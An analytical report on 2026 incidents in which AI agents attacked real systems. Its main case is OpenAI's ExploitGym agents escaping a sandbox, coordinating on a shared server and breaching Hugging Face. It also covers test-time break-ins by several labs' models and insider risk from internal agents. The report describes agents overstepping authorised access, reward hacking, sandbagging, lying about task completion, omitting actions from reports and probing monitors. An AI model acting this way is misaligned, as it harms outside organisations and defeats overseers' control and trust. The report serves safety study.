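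Agents help attackers mainly by reducing the skill and labour each attack needs. Anthropic found no entirely new kind of attack in the cyber operations it studied, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. But attacks now take less effort while the possible gain stays about the same, so targets that were once hardly worth the trouble become worth trying.

States and determined rivals already had reason to put great effort into attacking frontier developers. Autonomous agents may therefore matter more for the small companies around those developers, such as suppliers that test models or resell access. These companies may hold keys to frontier models but lack a frontier developer's security staff.

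## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a hacking test, and they thought the site might hold information about how OpenAI would grade them. Agents at OpenAI had been getting around restrictions since May, and staff had noticed some of this. A week after Hugging Face shut the intruding agents out, OpenAI learned that they were its own.

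### The warning signs in May and June

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet access, but agents in them could install software from an internal package server. Agents in different sandboxes shared this server, although OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents apart.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task, since the agent could not go online. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent kept trying for a long time and eventually attacked the package server to try to reach the internet. The attack failed, but the agent discovered that it could save files on the server.

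Four days later, an agent on another task needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

Agents soon started searching Hugging Face as well. On 13 May an agent that did have web access looked there for the missing protein file, because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from the site. It also tried an access token that a Hugging Face user had exposed publicly. On 26 May agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on the site, and asked for access to two restricted sets of test data. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July attack. But it shows that agents, including some that were not taking a hacking test, were already treating Hugging Face as a place to find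 test material.

The agents also used the package server to get onto the internet for the first time on 26 May. At about this time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 11 June the company began training an experimental model that it described as "highly persistent", according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This model later carried out most of the attack.

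By late June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. On 26 June agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

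On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Staff investigated and found that agents had taken it over. They removed the agents' access and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of this response did not realise the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered, although other staff had by then seen the board at least twice. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

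### The attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of those that later took part in the attack ran on the persistent model, according to METR. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the persistent model to keep working on hard problems and collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it. It was about the same size as Sol.

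OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

On 8 July agents again found a way to reach the internet and leave messages on the rebuilt server. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within about three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board by 13 July.

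The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others.

On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online to run a similar hacking test. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

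The next morning an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that were publicly exposed and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July it extracted internal credentials from one of Hugging Face's production servers. In the afternoon another agent began running its own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours the group had gone from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

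Hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined. The participants were a large share of the agents that found the board, but a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Nobody knows how many of the agents that didn't find the board would have joined if they had.

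The agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained complete control of at least one. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened a draft change to some private code with a misleading description, but the change never became part of the product.

Hugging Face's own investigation recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain material related to ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. The agents also read some technical records of search queries. Schneier (2026) reproduces the investigation's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

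At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not find out why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The remaining agents took the code repositories early on 13 July, and Hugging Face locked the agents out later that day.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the break-in through a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate suspicious signals from routine ones. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that autonomous agents had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement but did not yet know which model the agents used.

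Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

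OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's own network led its staff to the ExploitGym agents, which had meanwhile been breaking into the company's research systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the same outside storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The two companies had been investigating the same agents. OpenAI announced this the next day.

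The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came eleven days after they had regained internet access, and it was not set off by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

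### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Their findings explain why a test of hacking skill turned into an attack on another company.

The break-in began with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the flaw that the agent has to use can't give it the flag. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and found 198 out of 898. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

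Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

At this point the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. But some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They were wrong, since OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag.

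The agents therefore looked for a way to fool a check that didn't exist. They wanted to learn how the grader worked, and thought that records of other agents' attempts at the test might help. On 9 July the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym. It suggested asking the other agents for Hugging Face credentials, and they began looking for a way in.

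METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining. All 100 joined during the hour when most agents did. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
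| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had the AI pick one main reason for each agent. It classified about 60 per cent as mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 per cent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. The two aims overlap, because an agent might read another agent's attempt either to copy the solution or to see how the grader had responded.

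METR's account fits the evidence better than OpenAI's first public statement (2026), which, like Hugging Face's investigation, presented the attack as a search for solutions. Many agents already had the flag and were confident that their tasks had no solution. By late August, OpenAI also acknowledged that many agents had found the correct flag days earlier but kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader.

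Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, and others would not take particular steps, such as emailing a researcher to ask for data. Most carried on. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some decided that reporting the problem was not their job, and others saw no easy way to report it.

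### What the case shows about targeting

The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it held material about their test. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they were interested in AI companies in general or in harming an OpenAI competitor.

The same explanation fits the agents' other targets. They attacked OpenAI's package server because they could reach it and use it to get online. They took over the application on Modal while looking for ExploitGym solutions, and kept it because it was a convenient place to work from. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read information in the other two.

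The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. They found none, and it then seemed to abandon the attack, although METR notes that it may simply have run out of budget.

None of the reports records an attempt to copy model weights. This is fairly strong evidence that the agents weren't seeking them, because Hugging Face stores many models, and agents with administrator-level access to parts of its systems opened only five customer datasets. But anyone can freely download many of those models, so the case is weaker evidence of what such agents would do inside a company with secret weights.

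The reports also describe no attempt to take computing power to run or train models. The agents used other people's computers to launch attacks, move files and run commands. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service reasoned that the board had not forbidden using them and that it was free to see what they gave access to. METR does not say that the agent then used the service for anything else.

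Some evidence suggests that the agents had a wider interest in resources. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in METR's sample wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the group. This looks like a small version of convergent instrumental goals, though the group still wanted these things mainly to pass the test.

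The case is therefore evidence that agents may attack whoever holds something they need for their task, but not that they seek out AI developers in particular. Because frontier developers test many agents, other companies that hold test material have particular reason to worry about such attacks.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Most of this information became public only later. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported complaints that the company had not explained enough, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and the company promised a technical report after its review.

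METR's report, published on 26 August alongside OpenAI's, explains the agents' reasoning in detail. It leaves other questions open, partly because OpenAI set the investigation's scope. METR and Redwood agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's safeguards, or whether agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

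The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned only the first, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR estimates that the final collection covers just over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board in the week of the attack.

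The investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them and report back, and checked what they could by hand. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule this out.

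At least 96 transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, although all the examples that METR found were small experiments.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board, and Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's investigation support the main sequence of the attack. The counts of agents' motives are much less certain because they depend on Sol's interpretation of long and often cryptic reasoning. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans also depends on Sol's interpretation, and it would look stronger than it is if Sol interpreted other agents too charitably.

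METR's arrangements with OpenAI also raise a question about its independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what is noted in the report.

METR says it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a difficult experience might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, which an outside investigator could not have obtained without OpenAI's cooperation.

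### Misaligned agents or a badly contained test?

Some early coverage described the models as out of control. Fatimah (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement for the German broadcaster DW under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, objects that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them allowed.

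There is a good case for blaming the system. OpenAI told agents to hack, removed the usual safeguards, gave many of them tasks they could not complete, and left them a shared server they could use to communicate and get online. It had also missed or misjudged several warnings. OpenAI calls the result an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of conditions.

OpenAI later tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments, agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions from its public products. A separate reviewing model that it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

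This is useful evidence that ordinary customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way, but it is less reassuring about a test as large as the one in July. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, a few might still try to break out even at a hundredth of the original rate. If one of them found a way out, it could share it with the rest.

The events of May also suggest that the hacking test did not cause the behaviour. The agent that first attacked the package server had a spreadsheet to fill in, and the one that left the first request for help needed a protein file. Neither task called for hacking, but both agents ran into an obstacle and looked for a way round it that OpenAI had not intended.

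Training seems to have strengthened this habit. OpenAI found a case of reward hacking after asking an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In one of the training runs behind the persistent model, agents probed off-limits systems more and more often as training went on. Training also rewarded some agents for communicating in improvised ways.

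The agents' reasoning is further evidence of misalignment. Several wrote that the attack was unauthorised and then joined it. METR searched a sample of transcripts for agents that had concluded that Hugging Face was part of the exercise, and found none. If the agents had believed this, the attack would have been a misunderstanding caused by a confusing test.

Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face and why nobody stopped them for days, while misalignment explains why they tried. A properly sealed sandbox would have held them, and they would not have tried to get out if they had given up on impossible tasks. OpenAI accepts both explanations, since it describes the behaviour as misaligned and has since tightened both its sandboxes and its training.

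Under either explanation, the company that ran the test is still responsible. Schneier, a security specialist, compares the incident to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped, and asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. Schneier adds that the attack would have become an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company.

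## When other agents attacked real systems, did they choose AI developers?

As far as public accounts show, other agents mostly did not choose AI developers. In the other incidents that companies have disclosed, agents broke into organisations that shared a name with a practice target, had machines near a practice target on the network, or held data or money that a task required. The accounts identify the victim as an AI developer in only one case, and that developer had built the agent. However, several victims are unnamed, and nearly all the cases come from AI companies' own training and testing.

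### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. It described these cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed.

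All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, the security lab behind the MegaCorp experiments. Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the right target without success, then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. It made this mistake in four runs. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. It recognised that the site was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site.

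An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' practice targets and broke into them. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but another configuration mistake stopped the command from working. The model then found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read personal information about someone connected with the organisation.

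Claude Mythos 5's actions worried Anthropic the most. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically examine new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a live database. The model did not know this company existed when it published the package.

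Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name. A week later Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company. In a statement to CNN, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta's short statement did not name the company or explain why the model had attacked it, but Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

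In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during security testing in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials found in a public code repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information.

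The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a related problem in July, although it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute found 19 unauthorised events, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

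Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, and opened accounts with outside internet services. It was using these services to look for a way into the simulated network, which was its target. The institute noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour.

### Anthropic's judgement of its models

In July Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that runs a test). It withdrew that judgement in September after a longer investigation. Anthropic now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

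The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this more often but attacked about as often as before. But a plain statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

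Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission. In replays from the incident, it interacted with the real company's site about 69 per cent of the time, and evidence that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23 per cent, and in most of the remaining cases the model only read the site. An instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. This suggests the model attacked the company because it thought the exercise allowed it to, and Anthropic's account gives no sign that the company's line of business mattered.

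In similar replays that began where the research model had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, which makes its original decision look less reassuring. But when Anthropic offered it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. It had apparently gone looking for other machines because it still had a task to finish and no accepted way to abandon it.

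Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. The company was assessing its own products, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to transcripts and staff.

One of Anthropic's follow-up tests was a simplified copy of the July attack, in which a model could get the flag only by breaking into a simulated version of Hugging Face, an AI company. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs.

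In a separate simulation with other outside targets, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent. The two simulations differed too much to show that Claude models avoid AI companies. But if these models were generally drawn to AI companies, some would probably have attacked the simulated one. The result for the altered model suggests that training that rewards cheating is a cause of such attacks.

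### Agents that needed data or money

Some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October involved agents that had not been told to hack anything. OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June.

OpenAI marked two of the newly added cases as critical. In one, a research model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them.

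In the other case, a model had to retrieve figures from an organisation's public research dashboard. It entered the organisation's internal systems, changed a setting and downloaded non-public tables with 147,451 rows, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). It later restored the setting but did not disclose what it had done.

Another model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, had to update a cryptocurrency trading application. To finish, it needed to pay a fee on a test network, where the currency has no monetary value. The task supplied no funds and the model failed to get any for free, so it spent some from a stranger's wallet. It considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that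 the model left the spending out of its report. OpenAI discovered the case three months later.

These agents had a clear use for what they took. The purpose is less clear in another case from June, in which a model kept testing ways around its internet restrictions after it had obtained the statistics it was looking for. The Hacker News does not report why.

ROME, the Alibaba-backed agent that diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining, is the only agent in this group known to have misused an AI developer's property. According to *Let It Flow*, its team had already provisioned the chips, so it did not have to look for a company that had them.

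### What led the agents to their targets

| Agent | What it entered or used | What led it there | AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | An outside organisation's machine | Its own target had become unreachable | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's web application | Nearly the same name as the fictional target | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database | The company's scanner installed the model's package | No |
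| Anthropic research model | Other organisations' machines and accounts | Network addresses close to its target's | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | A website | An address that matched the fictional target's name | Not disclosed |
| Meta's Muse Spark | A company's systems | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies' systems | A shared name and exposed credentials | Not disclosed |
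| OpenAI research model | A government website | Hospital-bed data | No |
| OpenAI research model | An organisation's internal systems | Figures for a research task | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI model (GPT-5.6 Sol family) | A stranger's wallet | Funds to pay a fee | No |
| Alibaba-backed ROME | Its developer's chips and network | It was already running there | Yes, its own developer |

The first seven cases all come from Irregular's tests, with the same unintended internet connection, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence about what agents prefer. A test designer's choice of name, or the network address of a practice machine, largely determined who the victims were. Such accidents could hit an AI company as easily as any other company, so even if one of the unnamed victims turned out to be an AI developer, this alone would not show that the agent had wanted to attack one.

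The data and wallet cases are better evidence of how agents choose targets, because the agents went to places that held what their tasks needed, as the July agents did at Hugging Face. An agent looking for hospital statistics has little reason to try an AI company.

There is also some evidence against a hidden preference for attacking AI developers. The Claude models in the four incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, and for part of that time they had open internet access and none of the usual safeguards against hacking. No public account describes an agent using this freedom to seek a developer's model weights or to get chips for itself. Mythos 5 did look for money, but only to pay for a phone number that it needed for an email account. These accounts are reasonable evidence about current models with a narrow task, but much weaker evidence about an agent with long-term goals, which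 might wait for a better opportunity.

A direct test of whether agents prefer to target AI developers would need an agent that could get the same thing equally easily from an AI developer or another organisation. No agent had that choice in any of the disclosed incidents.

### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

AI developers keep detailed records of their training and tests, and after July they had a strong reason to search those records. Few other organisations can reconstruct what an agent did and why. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the break-in. If a bank's agent entered a supplier's systems today, perhaps nobody would find out, and if the bank did, it would have little reason to announce it.

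The sample therefore contains far more hacking tests than ordinary work does. In most of these cases, the developer had told the agent to break into something and had removed safeguards that its customers' agents would have. Break-ins were still rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about one in 23,500. This rate can't be used to estimate how often break-ins happen in ordinary use, where agents have different tasks and safeguards.

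The sample probably also exaggerates how often AI developers are victims. An agent in training runs on its developer's machines and network, and often has some of the developer's credentials. When it looks for a way around an obstacle, those systems are usually the nearest. ROME's mining fits this pattern, as do the July agents' attacks on OpenAI's package server and research systems. For an agent working at a hospital or a shipping company, the nearest systems would belong to someone other than an AI developer.

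But the way developers search for incidents could hide attacks on their own systems. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it was much better suited to finding attacks on outsiders than attacks that stayed inside Anthropic. When an agent damages only the developer's own systems, there is also no outside victim to notify.

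Most of the targets that outside researchers have found are not AI companies. One group reported undisclosed attacks by OpenAI's agents on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico, and a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026). Another group found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

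These researchers can find only what leaves public traces, so they are more likely to detect attacks on open websites than on a company's internal network. For other attacks, the public depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these.

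## What can an agent do when it already works inside a developer?

Agents that work inside a developer can usually read its code, start computing jobs and use some of its credentials. In early 2026 METR concluded that such agents could plausibly have set up small operations of their own at leading developers, but could not have protected those operations against a determined effort to stop them. In July, agents running in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. The agents were already running at OpenAI, and nothing suggests that they picked it as a target.

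### How much work developers give to agents

Developers now leave most of their programming and a growing share of their research to agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study from the safety lab Apollo Research, collects companies' published figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures on how often agents finish research tasks without help.

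| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time (August 2026) | about 30,000 |
| Anthropic | Share of newly merged code written by Claude (November 2026) | over 90% |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads (August 2026) | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work for each day of human work in research (November 2026) | 5.7 |
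| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided (published November 2026) | 46% |

Each company chooses what to measure, so these figures don't allow a fair comparison between the two companies. The agents' skill also varies by task. At OpenAI, they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks in inference (running finished models). People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model.

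Companies have a strong reason to remove people from the rest of the process. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Leading developers expect agents to be able to build their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

Agents that work inside a developer are close to most of what a thief would want. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that internal models often have access to training systems, safety tests, private code, security controls and model weights. These models may also be more capable than any model on sale. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some staff use versions without the safety filters that customers' models have.

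An agent often gets its access from the employee it works for. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, explains that most people who use agents at technology companies let them act with the user's permissions and without asking for approval each time. AI developers may be more careful, but unless they are much stricter, some of their agents can do whatever their research scientists can.

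### How an agent differs from a disloyal employee

Someone with this much access would count as an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a second Apollo Research paper, reduces insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, systems, people or other important resources, and may also have a special understanding of how the organisation works. The insider then does something that can damage national security, whether or not the damage is intentional. The paper concerns AI models in American government agencies and their contractors, but both elements also fit a developer if one replaces damage to national security with damage to the developer's models, research or customers.

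Agents that work inside a developer meet the first condition in their daily work, and some have also met the second. ROME diverted its developer's chips to cryptocurrency mining, and OpenAI's agents took over the server they were supposed to install software from.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. This is a good argument for limiting an agent's access as strictly as an employee's, but models and human insiders differ in some ways that matter for security.

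An employee who steals from a developer usually hopes to gain something and risks punishment. Linwei Ding, who took Google's chip secrets, hoped to build a company on them and was sentenced to prison. Employers can look for debts and grievances, and they rely on fear of dismissal or prison to deter most people. An agent has no salary or career, so neither method works on it. Its reasons for breaking a rule come from its training, its instructions and, as in July, messages from other agents.

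Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a flaw that leads one of them to break a rule is probably present in all of them. One thief in an office is weak evidence about the other employees, because people differ from one another. Agents are also harder to dismiss than employees. According to OpenAI, staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work by the family of models behind the attack. They later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

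A developer investigating an agent has some advantages that an employer investigating a suspected thief lacks. It can read the agent's written reasoning, and it can repeatedly put copies of the same model into the same situation to see what they do, as Anthropic did after its own incidents.

Most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover agents. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats theft and sabotage by models as insider threats, and requires the AI developers that sign it to protect against them.

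### What METR found at four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could set up and maintain a rogue deployment that nobody had approved (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether the company's safeguards would fail to stop them (opportunity).

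METR tested agents' capabilities with six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. 80,000 Hours reports that they could also take roughly as much compute as their human user had access to, set it up to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

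Agents were much weaker at judgement and stealth. A METR researcher wrote 16 good and 16 bad strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. When agents tried to hide something, they made obvious mistakes, such as giving excuses that did not make sense. They also struggled with open-ended work. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

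METR drew its evidence of motive largely from real incidents and from cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Another model obtained the answer key for its task and made its answer worse because it reasoned that a perfect score might look suspicious. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for its predecessor.

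In the case most relevant to rogue deployments, Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an older model, but the account it was supposed to use had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer tested only the results, then found and used a free model online instead.

80,000 Hours considers the need for more compute to finish a task the main reason that an agent of mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Companies usually limit how much compute an agent can use on a task, and more would make the agent more likely to finish. By contrast, METR was not aware of any case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

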